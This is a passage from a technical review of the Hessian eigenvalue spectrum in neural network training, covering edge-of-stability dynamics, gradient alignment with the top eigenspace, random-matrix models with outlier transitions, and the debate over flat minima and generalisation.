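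Cai and colleagues looked for an equivalent in language models, where the limit also depends on the noise between batches and on Adam's rescaling. They tested each checkpoint by simulation:

1. Replace the loss of each batch by its quadratic approximation at the checkpoint.
2. Add a small penalty that cancels the most negative curvature, so that only positive curvature can cause divergence.
3. Train on this approximation from the checkpoint with a range of learning rates, using the same batches each time.
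4. Record the lowest learning rate at which the weights move beyond a fixed distance.

In one example, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the training learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. At most of the checkpoints shown, the boundary between stability and divergence was close to 1.0 times the training learning rate, which means that training was running at the edge of stability.

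Training did not always run at the edge of stability. The smallest model trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, spent much of its time there with batches of 512 or 1,024 sequences, but with batches of 256, the simulations after the early phase were stable at every learning rate tested. Very high learning rates pushed training beyond the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the simulated stability limit on the learning rate averaged only a tenth of the rate in use, and the final loss was worse.

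### Learning-rate cuts and late training

Ghorbani and colleagues compared the spectrum of ResNet-32 just before and after a learning rate cut at step 40,000. The large eigenvalues shrank substantially and the density fell everywhere except in a tiny interval around zero, and these changes lasted.

They called this extremely surprising because other researchers had suggested that lower learning rates lead to sharper minima. On this account, small steps can enter narrow valleys that large steps jump across, which would make the large eigenvalues grow.

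Cohen and colleagues saw the outliers grow in full-batch training. They trained a network at a step size of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness, which is the largest Hessian eigenvalue, immediately began to rise and stopped only near the new limit of 300. This is consistent with the step size having limited the sharpness.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. ResNet-32 was trained on small batches with the cross-entropy loss, and a learning-rate cut usually makes the training loss fall quickly. As the loss falls, predictions become more confident and the Gauss-Newton term shrinks, which could outweigh any tendency of the network to become sharper. Neither group tested this by making the same cut with the same network under both losses.

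In the language models of Cai and colleagues, the outcome depended on the size of the learning rate cut. Immediately after a cut, training was well inside the stable range. After smaller cuts, the simulated limit on the stable learning rate gradually fell to the new learning rate, and training returned to the edge. After larger cuts, the limit stayed far above the learning rate for the rest of the run. The limit depends on batch noise as well as sharpness, so it does not directly show which way the largest eigenvalue moved.

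In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer saw the largest eigenvalue grow at first, stay large for most of training and then decline. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the decline began around step 10,000, when the loss and accuracy had levelled off. They considered their plots too rough to fit a formula to the decline.

The smaller eigenvalues change too. Papyan found that training longer on a fixed number of images moved the cross-class and within-group parts of the Gauss-Newton term's spectrum apart, while using more images with the same amount of training brought them closer together. He concluded that the covariance of the gradients varies during training, contrary to Chaudhari and Soatto's earlier claim that it stays approximately constant.

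### The gradient moves into the top subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues also measured how the gradient relates to the outliers. For a task with k classes, they took the top subspace to be the space spanned by the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If g is the gradient and g_top is its component in that subspace, the measure is

f_top = ‖g_top‖² / ‖g‖²

The fraction of the gradient's squared norm in the top subspace, spanned by the k Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in that subspace. For a random direction in a network with M weights, this fraction would average k/M, which is almost zero.

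The experiments used a fully connected network trained on MNIST and two convolutional networks, one of them ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained with small batches, but g and the Hessian were computed on the whole training set. In all three networks, f_top started small and quickly rose to a value close to 1.

To cover more cases, they used a measure that needs only one Hessian-vector product:

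overlap = gᵀHg / (‖g‖ ‖Hg‖)

If the bulk eigenvalues are exactly zero, the overlap cannot be larger than the square root of f_top. An overlap of 0.96 then implies that f_top is at least 0.92, and an overlap of 0.86 implies at least 0.74. The averages over the last 1,000 steps were:

| Data | Network and training | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected, smooth activation | 0.96 |
| MNIST | fully connected, batches of 256 | 0.97 |
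| MNIST | fully connected, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, random labels | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, trained with Adam | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional, with dropout and batch normalisation | 0.93 |
| Noisy sine curve (regression) | fully connected | 0.99 |

The top subspace also changed slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured how much of the subspace at a later step lay inside the subspace at an earlier one. After about the first 100 steps, this overlap stayed substantial over long periods, although individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the subspace. The subspace spanned by the next ten eigenvectors was not stable in this way. Stability was greatest for subspaces of up to nine dimensions and declined from ten onwards, which suggests k − 1 stable directions, where k = 10 is the number of classes.

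In experiments on MNIST, the size of the subspace depended on the labels. Relabelling the digits as even or odd left only two large eigenvalues, even though the images still showed ten different digits. With randomly shuffled labels, there were still ten large eigenvalues. The number of outliers followed the number of distinct labels rather than the number of clusters in the images, which partly answers the question left open by the cluster experiments of 2017.

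Ghorbani and colleagues had seen the same concentration in ResNet-32 without batch normalisation and considered it harmful, because it leaves almost no gradient in the shallow directions. Gur-Ari and colleagues instead suggested that learning might happen mostly within the top subspace. A small step of size s along the negative gradient lowers the loss by about s‖g‖². Using only g_top, the part of the gradient in the top subspace, would lower it by about s‖g_top‖², which is almost as much. They noted that training on g_top alone could change the spectrum or make the subspace less stable, and left that for further study.

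### Training with part of the gradient removed

Song, Ahn and Yun (2024), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, ran the missing experiment. They trained a fully connected network on 5,000 MNIST digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and a small transformer on 1,000 sentences with two classes. All three used squared error. They trained normally until a running average of ‖g_top‖ / ‖g‖ passed 0.95, which corresponds to an f_top of about 0.90. They then continued in one of three ways:

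- SGD, the ordinary update
- Dom-SGD, which keeps only the part of each update in the top subspace
- Bulk-SGD, which removes that part and keeps the rest

Under Dom-SGD, the loss stopped falling and even rose slowly. Bulk-SGD lowered the loss as effectively as ordinary SGD, although it discarded most of each update. The top subspace was recomputed at every step, so an outdated subspace can't explain these results. Both networks were far from fully trained at the switch, with a training accuracy of about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer.

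Other researchers have reproduced this in local SGD, where several computers train copies of a network separately and average their weights from time to time. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) applied the same split to the averaged updates. Training on the top part alone stalled or diverged, while training on the rest closely matched the ordinary method and sometimes converged slightly faster.

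### How both findings can hold

The gradient can lie almost entirely in directions that account for little of the remaining loss. At a distance d from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the loss is ½λd² and the squared gradient is λ²d², which is 2λ times the loss. If two directions contribute equally to the loss but one has an eigenvalue 1,000 times larger, its squared gradient is also 1,000 times larger.

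Song and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

L(x, y) = ½ (1000x² + y²)

which is the average of two training examples with losses L + 100xy and L − 100xy. SGD picks one of the two at random at each step, and the step size is 0.0001. Starting from (1, 1), x falls close to zero within about a hundred steps, while y takes about 7,000 steps to halve.

The noise keeps x from settling at zero. When y is 0.5, the choice of example adds +50 or −50 to the gradient in the x direction. This keeps x at a typical distance of about 0.0115 from zero:

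| | Steep direction x | Shallow direction y |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 1,000 | 1 |
| Distance from the minimum | 0.0115 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the squared gradient | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Loss | 0.066 | 0.125 |

The top direction, x, has 99.8 per cent of the squared gradient but only about a third of the loss. SGD cannot remove that third, because at each step the gradient lowers the expected loss in the x direction by 0.013 and the noise raises it by the same amount. Dom-SGD moves only x, so it makes no further progress, while Bulk-SGD moves only y, where the loss can still fall.

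The argument of Gur-Ari and colleagues left out the noise. It is correct for a step small enough that noise does not matter, but not for repeated steps at a normal size. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives exact conditions on the step size under which each kind of projected update lowers the expected loss. For a single steep direction with eigenvalue λ and gradient noise of variance v, the condition is

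s < 2λx² / (λ²x² + v)

In the example, at x = 1 with v = 2,500, any step size below about 0.002 lowers the loss. At x = 0.0115, the limit is 0.0001, which is the step size in use.

Song and colleagues confirmed the role of noise in the MNIST network. When they switched from small batches to the full training set at step 20,000, the alignment with the top subspace disappeared almost at once. When they switched another run from the full set to small batches, the alignment appeared just as quickly. But full-batch and small-batch training followed nearly the same path through weight space.

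At the edge of stability, the gradient aligns with the top subspace even without batch noise, because the weights oscillate across the valley along the steep directions. This part of the gradient reverses from step to step, and *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* describes it as tending to cancel itself out. Song and colleagues repeated the removal experiment in this regime, using full-batch training with a step size of 0.1. Updates restricted to the top subspace again failed to lower the loss, and updates without that component worked as well as the full ones.

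Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient correctly, but their title, "Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace," overstates the result. Their solvable example, a classifier without hidden layers whose two classes are single points, did not expose the problem because its bulk eigenvalues are exactly zero. In that example the loss never changes along the bulk directions, so all learning has to happen in the top subspace. In real networks, the loss has small but nonzero slopes along many directions.

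### Momentum, Adam and the use of the top subspace

Momentum and Adam weaken the alignment between the updates and the top subspace. Song and colleagues compared each method's effective learning rate in each part of weight space, which is how far the method moved along the gradient there divided by the size of the gradient there. For plain gradient descent, this is the step size. The table gives averages over the first 1,000 steps of training the small transformer on full batches.

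| Method | Step size | Effective rate in the top subspace | Effective rate elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.001 | 0.0325 | 0.4672 |
| Adam with momentum 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 2.6639 |

Much of momentum's effect follows from simple arithmetic. With β = 0.9, a constant gradient eventually produces steps 10 times the ordinary size, while a gradient that reverses at every step produces steps about half the ordinary size. Across several networks and datasets, training was faster when the effective learning rate outside the top subspace was higher. This is a correlation from small experiments, but it fits the removal results. With both momentum and Adam, restricting updates to the top subspace still stopped the loss from falling.

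Movement in the top subspace helps to keep the sharpness down. Song and colleagues found that the sharpness rose faster under Bulk-SGD, which removes this movement, than under SGD, and that it fell under Dom-SGD. The central-flow account predicts the faster rise, because Bulk-SGD removes the oscillations that push the sharpness down. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) used Bulk-SGD from the first step on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. When training did not diverge, the accuracy was often as good as with SGD or better, but at larger learning rates training frequently diverged early. Weakening the steep part of the update instead of removing it might avoid this. *DOME* (2025) does this, treating the steep directions as a source of noise to filter out.

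Training can work within a small subspace if its eigenvectors are chosen by their alignment with the current gradient instead of by the size of their eigenvalues. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) tested this on networks that learn to solve physical equations, updating the selection as training went on. Training worked when the subspace captured nearly all of the gradient's energy (its squared norm) and a line search chose the size of each step. Capturing nearly all of it matters because, in the example of Song and colleagues, the last 0.2 per cent produces all the lasting progress.

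## Mathematical models of the spectrum

The oldest mathematical models of the spectrum treat the loss, or its Hessian, as random. They correctly predict that critical points with lower loss have fewer negative eigenvalues, but they produce no outliers. Later models add a fixed pattern to a random matrix, which produces an outlier once the pattern is strong enough.

### Critical points of random functions

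In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated how many critical points a Gaussian field has at each height, and what fraction of the Hessian's eigenvalues is negative at those points. Their Gaussian field is a random function that gives every point of an N-dimensional space a normally distributed height with mean zero, and gives nearby points similar heights. Their intended applications were glasses and string theory, not neural networks.

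When N is large, the eigenvalues at a critical point follow the semicircle law. The semicircle always has the same radius, but its centre depends on the height E of the critical point:

centre = radius × E / E_c

Here E_c is a negative threshold height that depends on how quickly the field varies. At the average height of zero, the semicircle is centred on zero, so half the eigenvalues are negative. As the height falls, the semicircle moves to the right. At E_c its left edge reaches zero, so below that height almost all critical points are minima.

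| E / E_c | Share of negative eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 19.6% |
| 0.8 | 5.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.9% |
| 1 | 0 |

Near the threshold, the share is approximately

0.60 × (1 − E / E_c)^(3/2)

The exponent comes from the shape of the semicircle. Near the edge, its density grows as the square root of the distance from the edge, so the area under it grows as the 3/2 power of that distance.

Minima are more common when the whole semicircle can shift. In a random symmetric matrix with independent entries, half the eigenvalues are typically negative, and the probability of any other share falls exponentially with N². For the Hessian of a Gaussian field, the probability of a shift falls exponentially only with N, so the field can still have many minima.

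If a training loss behaved like such a field, almost every critical point with a high loss would be a saddle, and nearly all minima would have losses close to the lowest possible.

Bray and Dean noted that in simulations of glass-forming liquids, the share of negative eigenvalues grew linearly with energy, up to a share of about 0.1, and not as the 3/2 power that their model predicts. They suggested that real landscapes may differ from Gaussian ones, or that the simulations found an unrepresentative set of critical points because each search started from a state in equilibrium.

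### A test on small networks

In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) tested the prediction on neural networks, which they believed no one had done before. They trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels and used Newton's method to look for critical points.

Newton's method suits this search because it can converge to saddles, which also makes it bad at training. It divides the gradient by the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a negative eigenvalue reverses the step and moves the weights towards a saddle instead of away from it. In the two-weight model f = ab, gradient descent from a = b = 0.1 moves towards the minimum at (1, 1), while one Newton step from the same point lands at a = b ≈ −0.002, very close to the saddle at the origin.

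For MNIST, Dauphin and colleagues ran 200 searches. Half started from points along 20 training runs, with a little noise added, and half started near random weights. For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 tanh networks for 10 to 300 passes through the data and then switched them to Newton's method.

The critical points lay along a rising curve, as the theory predicts, with a larger share of negative eigenvalues at higher error. The spectra also shifted left as the error rose. But they were not semicircular, and they had a large peak at zero, which Dauphin and colleagues took as a sign that a plateau surrounds every critical point. They reported this peak two years before Sagun, Bottou and LeCun studied how it grows with network size.

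The experiment supports the link between loss and negative eigenvalues, but it is weak evidence for the Gaussian-field model. A general tendency for worse critical points to have more descending directions would also produce a rising curve. Bray and Dean's concern about biased searches applies too, because many of the searches started on or near a training path. So many eigenvalues are close to zero that the share of negative ones depends partly on the signs of tiny numbers.

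### Adding two random matrices

Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, separately modelled the two terms of the Hessian for a network with squared error. They treated the residual term as a random symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues follow the semicircle law, and the Gauss-Newton term as the covariance matrix of random data, whose eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law.

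Computing the spectrum of the sum from the spectra of its two terms requires strong assumptions. The data and the weights must all be independent, normally distributed random numbers. The two terms must also be "free" of each other, which roughly means that their eigenvectors point in unrelated directions. In a real network, however, the terms share the same weights and examples, and training has adjusted the weights to the data.

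The result depends on the loss ε and on φ, the number of weights divided by the number of data points. Suppose that the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues average 1 and the residual term's semicircle has variance 2ε, so that it widens as the fit gets worse. The lower edge of the combined spectrum then reaches zero at the loss

ε_c = (1 − 20φ − 8φ² + (1 + 8φ)^(3/2)) / 16

With very few weights per data point, ε_c is close to 0.125. It falls to 0.044 at φ = 0.25, to 0.011 at φ = 0.5 and to zero at φ = 1. All critical points with a loss below ε_c are minima. Above ε_c, the number of negative eigenvalues at first grows as the 3/2 power of the excess loss because, as in the Gaussian field, the eigenvalue density near the edge grows as the square root of the distance from it. Pennington and Bahri's simulations supported the exponent.

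The threshold falls because the lower edge of the Marchenko-Pastur band, at (1 − √φ)², moves towards zero as φ approaches 1. A smaller residual term can then push some eigenvalues below zero.

When there are more weights than data points, some eigenvalues of the Gauss-Newton term are exactly zero, and any residual term spreads them to both sides of zero. At φ = 10, 90 per cent of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are zero, so about 45 per cent of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative even when the loss is tiny. This part of the model agrees with the results for the 2017 MNIST networks, where the number of negative eigenvalues grew in proportion to the number of weights but their magnitudes stayed very small.

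Pennington and Bahri also found, but could not explain, that when networks had to memorise data, the loss at the minima was close to ½(1 − φ)², where φ is the ratio of weights to data points. This formula gives a loss of 0.125 when there are half as many weights as data points, and zero when the two numbers are equal.

### No outliers and the wrong bulk

Neither model produces a small group of outliers. Independent entries with mean zero have no preferred direction, so the eigenvalues spread over a continuous band, sometimes with a spike at zero. With 100 weights per data point, for instance, 99 per cent of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues are zero and the rest lie between 81 and 121 times the average. There is one nonzero eigenvalue for every data point, so a network trained on 50,000 images would have 50,000 of them rather than ten.

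The assumptions exclude the known causes of outliers, which are inputs with a non-zero mean and average gradients that differ between classes.

The bulk also has the wrong shape, because the combined spectrum ends at a sharp edge and lacks the power-law tail that Papyan measured. *Beyond Random Matrix Theory for Deep Networks* (2020) compared the spectra of trained networks with those of standard random matrices, and then tested alternatives. Two matched well: "percolated" matrices, which have randomly chosen entries set to zero, and products of several random matrices. Products are a natural candidate because the derivatives of a deep network are products of one matrix per layer.

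Random matrices describe the fine structure of the spectrum better than its overall shape. In the doctoral thesis *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, Baskerville (2023) examined the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues in real networks and found the same local statistics as in random matrices. In a large random symmetric matrix, fewer than one gap in 100 is shorter than a tenth of the average gap, compared with almost one in ten for independent random numbers. Matrices with very different eigenvalue densities can have the same local statistics, so this agreement does little to explain why a bulk and outliers form.

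### When a signal becomes an outlier

Adding a fixed pattern to a random matrix can produce an outlier. Let X be a large random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues follow the semicircle law with standard deviation σ, so they run from −2σ to 2σ. Adding a signal of strength θ along a unit vector u gives X + θuuᵀ. The signal alone has one nonzero eigenvalue, θ.

Suppose that the sum has an eigenvalue λ outside the bulk, with eigenvector v. Then

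(λ − X)v = θ(u · v)u

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of λ − X, and then by uᵀ, removes v:

1/θ = uᵀ(λ − X)⁻¹u

If u has no special relation to X, its components are spread evenly over the eigenvectors of X. The right-hand side is then the average of 1/(λ − x) over all the eigenvalues x of X. This average is largest when λ is at the edge of the bulk, where it equals 1/σ, and it shrinks as λ moves away. If θ is less than σ, then 1/θ is larger than the average can ever be, so no eigenvalue lies outside the bulk. If θ is greater than σ, the equation has the solution

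λ = θ + σ²/θ

The squared cosine of the angle between the outlier's eigenvector and u is 1 − σ²/θ². For σ = 1, the bulk ends at 2, and the numbers are:

| Signal θ | Largest eigenvalue | Squared cosine with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1 | 2 (edge of the bulk) | 0 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

A signal of 0.5 cannot be detected from the matrix's largest eigenvalue or its eigenvector. Above the threshold, noise makes the outlier larger than the signal alone would.

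Baik, Ben Arous and Péché analysed this threshold for covariance matrices in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, and it is now called the BBP transition after them. In their setting, the data have variance 1 in every direction except a few, where the variance is ℓ. If there are as many samples as variables, the bulk extends from 0 to 4, and an outlier appears only when ℓ is above 2. At ℓ = 3 it lies at 4.5. More samples make weaker signals detectable. With four samples per variable, the bulk ends at 2.25, the threshold drops to 1.5, and ℓ = 3 gives an outlier at about 3.4.

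They proved this for complex-valued normal data and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009), in *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, proved a general version that covers real symmetric matrices and almost any bulk of finite width, with the semicircle formula above as a special case.

This result fills the gap in the earlier models. The average gradients of the classes act as the signal in the Gauss-Newton term, and the scatter of single examples acts as the noise. Fort and Ganguli connected their random model of clustered gradients to the BBP transition. However, the theorem assumes that the bulk ends at a definite edge, and a power-law tail like the one Papyan measured makes it harder to tell where the bulk ends and the outliers begin.

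### Noise from small batches

The same theory describes the Hessian of a small batch. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) models the loss of a batch as the true loss plus a random function scaled by a factor that depends on the batch size. The batch Hessian is then the true Hessian plus a random matrix. Baskerville's thesis applies this model to the outliers of batch Hessians, and argues that the noise obscures all but the sharp directions of the true loss.

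The semicircle formula gives a rough size for the effect. Averaging over b independent examples reduces the noise by a factor of √b. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 32/√b and the true Hessian has outliers at 10 and 3, with all other eigenvalues at zero.

| Batch size | Edge of the bulk | True outlier at 10 appears at | True outlier at 3 appears at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 16.4 | hidden |
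| 64 | 8 | 11.6 | hidden |
| 1,024 | 2 | 10.1 | 3.3 |

A Hessian computed on a small batch therefore overestimates the sharpness and has too few outliers. It also has negative eigenvalues that the true Hessian does not have, because the noise bulk extends as far below zero as above it.

Granziol's estimates for language models show the same tendencies, since more text reduced the negative eigenvalues of one model and increased the number of outliers in another. The agreement is only qualitative, because the semicircle describes real bulks poorly. The noise in a real batch is probably also related to the signal, since a batch with few examples of a class lacks some of that class's curvature.

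### Outliers that point to the answer

Two recent studies use the BBP transition to find out when curvature can guide a two-layer network with random inputs towards a solution. In both, the number of training examples per input dimension determines the outcome.

*Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) studies the Hessian before training starts. A "student" network has to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network, and each network averages the squared outputs of its hidden neurons. With one hidden neuron in each, the task is phase retrieval, which means finding an unknown direction when each example gives only the square of the input's component along it.

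With too few examples, the student's Hessian at random weights has only a bulk. Above a threshold number of examples, an outlier appears below the bulk. Its eigenvector, the direction of lowest curvature, correlates with the teacher's weights before the student is trained.

Adding neurons to the student usually lowers the threshold, but in a few cases raises it slightly. As the student gets very wide, the threshold approaches half the number of input dimensions times the number of teacher neurons. With 1,000 inputs and one teacher neuron, that is 500 examples, which matches the known minimum for recovering any information about the teacher.

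The shape of the bulk's edge determines whether the correlation with the teacher appears gradually or suddenly. If the density falls to zero as a square root, the correlation grows gradually from zero, as in the semicircle example. If the density decays exponentially, which tends to happen in wide students, the correlation jumps to a finite value at the threshold. In networks of finite size, this jump can begin with well under the predicted number of examples.

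*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) tracks the Hessian during gradient descent when the target depends on only a few directions of the input. The network starts to learn some of these directions within a fixed number of steps, but others are hard to learn because of a symmetry. For example, if the target is the square of a component, flipping the component's sign leaves the target unchanged, so the average gradient contains no information about the direction.

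They proved that the weights stay almost perpendicular to the hard directions for any fixed number of steps. They also proved that above a certain number of examples, the Hessian develops negative outliers during training whose eigenvectors align with the hard directions. Gradient descent could then leave its plateau by following the negative curvature.

For phase retrieval with a single neuron, they predicted that this takes about 6.0 examples per input dimension. The best algorithms need 0.5. Simulations with 1,000 to 4,000 input dimensions, repeated 60 times for each setting, agreed well with the prediction.

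The transition may also explain "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. In a run with 17.5 examples per dimension, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value. Later the network learned the hidden direction, and the difference between the two losses disappeared. The closer the number of examples is to the threshold, the less the outlier stands out from the bulk and the longer the network takes to start learning the direction.

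The proof covers the Hessian after a fixed number of steps. The claim that gradient descent later follows the outlier is a hypothesis based on a heuristic argument and the simulations.

The outliers in both studies lie at the lower edge of the bulk, whereas those of trained classifiers are large and positive. The studies are therefore more relevant to the start of training, when Ghorbani and colleagues saw large negative eigenvalues in ResNet-32, than to the end. Ben Arous and colleagues (2023) studied a setting closer to that of trained classifiers. They proved that when networks with one or two layers learn to classify points from several high-dimensional clusters, stochastic gradient descent quickly aligns with the outlier directions as these emerge. Gur-Ari and colleagues had measured a similar alignment, although experiments by Song and colleagues showed that the loss need not fall mainly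 along those directions.

### Two groups of eigenvalues from depth alone

All these models attribute outliers to a pattern in the data or in the target. In the linear networks of Deng and colleagues, by contrast, the gap between the two groups of nonzero eigenvalues comes from the number of layers, L. The networks use squared error, and the inputs and target are equally balanced. The target is a matrix of rank r that is equally strong along the r directions it uses.

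A chain of L weights shows how depth separates the groups. Every weight in the chain is 1, so the chain passes its one input unchanged to its one output, as the target requires. The last hidden neuron also feeds a second output through a weight of 0, and the target for this output is always zero.

Changing any one of the L weights in the chain changes the first output, so its gradient is (1, 1, …, 1, 0), with squared length L. The second output changes only with its own weight, because the rest of the chain is multiplied by 0, so its gradient is (0, 0, …, 0, 1), with squared length 1. If the inputs have an average square of 1, the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues are L and 1. With L = 2 and no second output, this is the two-weight model at (1, 1), whose only nonzero eigenvalue is 2.

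The general theorem works in the same way. Curvature accumulates over all L layers when both the input direction and the output direction belong to the target. If only one of them does, only the first or the last layer contributes. In a simulation with three layers, 10 inputs, 16 outputs, 20 neurons in each hidden layer and a target of rank 4, the upper group had 16 eigenvalues, about 3 times as large as the 72 in the lower group. The other 832 of the 920 eigenvalues were zero.

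If the starting weights are not quite uniform, the two groups become bands, and the ratio is still proportional to L. The theorem also requires the layers to be matched to each other and to the target at the start.

The theorem refutes the claim that a gap between the nonzero eigenvalues requires unbalanced data. The data still matter, because the lower group exists only if the target leaves some input or output directions unused. If the numbers of inputs and outputs are equal and the target has full rank, the formula gives no eigenvalues in the lower group.

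The main difficulty in applying the result to real networks is the size of the gap. Deng and colleagues describe the upper eigenvalues as "orders of magnitude" larger, but a factor of L, the number of layers, reaches two orders of magnitude only at 100 layers.

There is no proof for nonlinear networks. Deng and colleagues repeated the simulation with a tanh function after each layer, for depths from two to seven, and the ratio again closely followed the depth. The networks were small and used the same balanced data and low-rank target. Nobody has combined depth with class structure in one model, so it is unknown whether the two effects add, multiply or overlap in a deep classifier.

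## What the spectrum does and does not show about flatness and generalisation

Researchers have concluded from the bulk near zero and the few outliers that flat minima generalise better (do better on new examples), that the flat directions join different solutions into one basin, and that the number of near-zero eigenvalues is the number of weights the network does not use. Second derivatives at a single point cannot establish any of these conclusions.

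### The flat-minima hypothesis

In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, which they defined as a large connected region of weights with almost the same error. Weights in such a region need only a few digits of precision, so the solution takes fewer bits to describe. By Occam's razor, the simpler solution should generalise better.

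Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016. They found that networks trained with large batches ended in sharper minima and did slightly worse on new examples than networks trained with small batches, even when both fitted the training set about equally well. They measured sharpness as the largest rise in the loss within a small distance r of the minimum, divided by one plus the loss at the minimum. On a quadratic loss the largest rise is ½λr², where λ is the top eigenvalue, so the measure depends mainly on the outliers. Sagun and colleagues saw larger outliers after large-batch training, which is consistent with this finding.

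The flatness hypothesis concerns the sizes of the eigenvalues. The split into a bulk and a few outliers does not by itself show whether a network generalises. Gur-Ari and colleagues found ten large eigenvalues even in a network trained on MNIST with shuffled labels, which cannot have learned a rule that works on new digits.

### The rescaling objection

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues pointed out in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that the loss can have very different curvature at weights that compute the same function. In the two-weight model, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all compute the same function, but the top eigenvalues are 2, 4.25 and about 100 respectively. All three therefore do equally well on new data.

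In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same rescaling multiplies the first layer's weights by α and divides the second layer's by α. This divides the second derivatives within the first layer by α², multiplies those within the second layer by α² and leaves the mixed ones unchanged. With α = 2, the Hessian with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) becomes the one with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4), which is the Hessian at (2, 0.5). Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent minimum with a top eigenvalue as large as one likes.

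Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once, up to the number of nonzero eigenvalues minus the number of weights in the smallest layer. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region cannot distinguish between minima of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, because it is infinite for all of them. In the two-weight model, the region with loss below ε is a strip around the curve ab = 1. As a grows, the strip's width shrinks only in proportion to 1/a, so its total area is infinite.

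Keskar's measure fails because rescaling can bring one layer close to zero. From (0.1, 10), a step of length 0.1 can set a to zero, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. From (1, 1), a step of the same length raises the loss by at most about 0.011. Dinh and colleagues could not construct a similar counterexample for Keskar's other measure, which searches only a random subspace, except in networks with weight normalisation.

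The objection shows that curvature alone cannot explain why a function generalises. It does not rule out a correlation between curvature and generalisation among trained networks, because training is more likely to reach some equivalent weights than others. For example, gradient descent with a step size above 0.02 cannot settle at (10, 0.1), where the sharpness is 100. Sagun and colleagues replied that any measure of width is relative, and that they compared relative values across their set-ups.

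There is also a limit to how much rescaling can flatten a minimum. On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness a² + b² can grow without bound but never falls below 2. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) gives a similar lower bound for linear networks of any depth. The bound grows as any one weight matrix shrinks, so a single small matrix is enough to make a minimum very sharp.

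### Measures that ignore rescaling

A better response is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change. In the two-weight model, the second derivative with respect to a is b² at a minimum. Multiplying it by a² gives (ab)², which is 1 at every minimum. In 2021, Petzka and colleagues published a similar measure for the last layer of a network, called Relative Flatness, which multiplies blocks of the Hessian by products of the weights. They found that it correlated strongly with good generalisation.

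Later tests on larger and more varied models were less favourable. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko et al. (2023) tested several versions of adaptive sharpness, another measure designed to be unaffected by rescaling. They trained networks from scratch on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the image model CLIP and the language model BERT. Sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. It correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, which could be associated with better or worse generalisation depending on the set-up. In several cases, sharper minima had lower error on data unlike the training data.

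Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on small-image datasets, with and without common aids to generalisation: weight decay, data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains the network to have a low loss at nearby weights as well. The networks trained with these aids often did better on new images but reached sharper minima, even by measures that are unaffected by rescaling the weights. SAM often had this effect too, although it was designed to find flatter minima.

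Flatter minima were associated with smaller gaps between training and test performance among the networks trained without any aids, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling such groups can hide or reverse a trend within one of them, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

In a simpler experiment, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points. As they moved the classes closer together, the minima became sharper, but the networks still classified new points perfectly. Sharpness can therefore reflect how fine a distinction the function must make, as well as how badly the network has overfitted.

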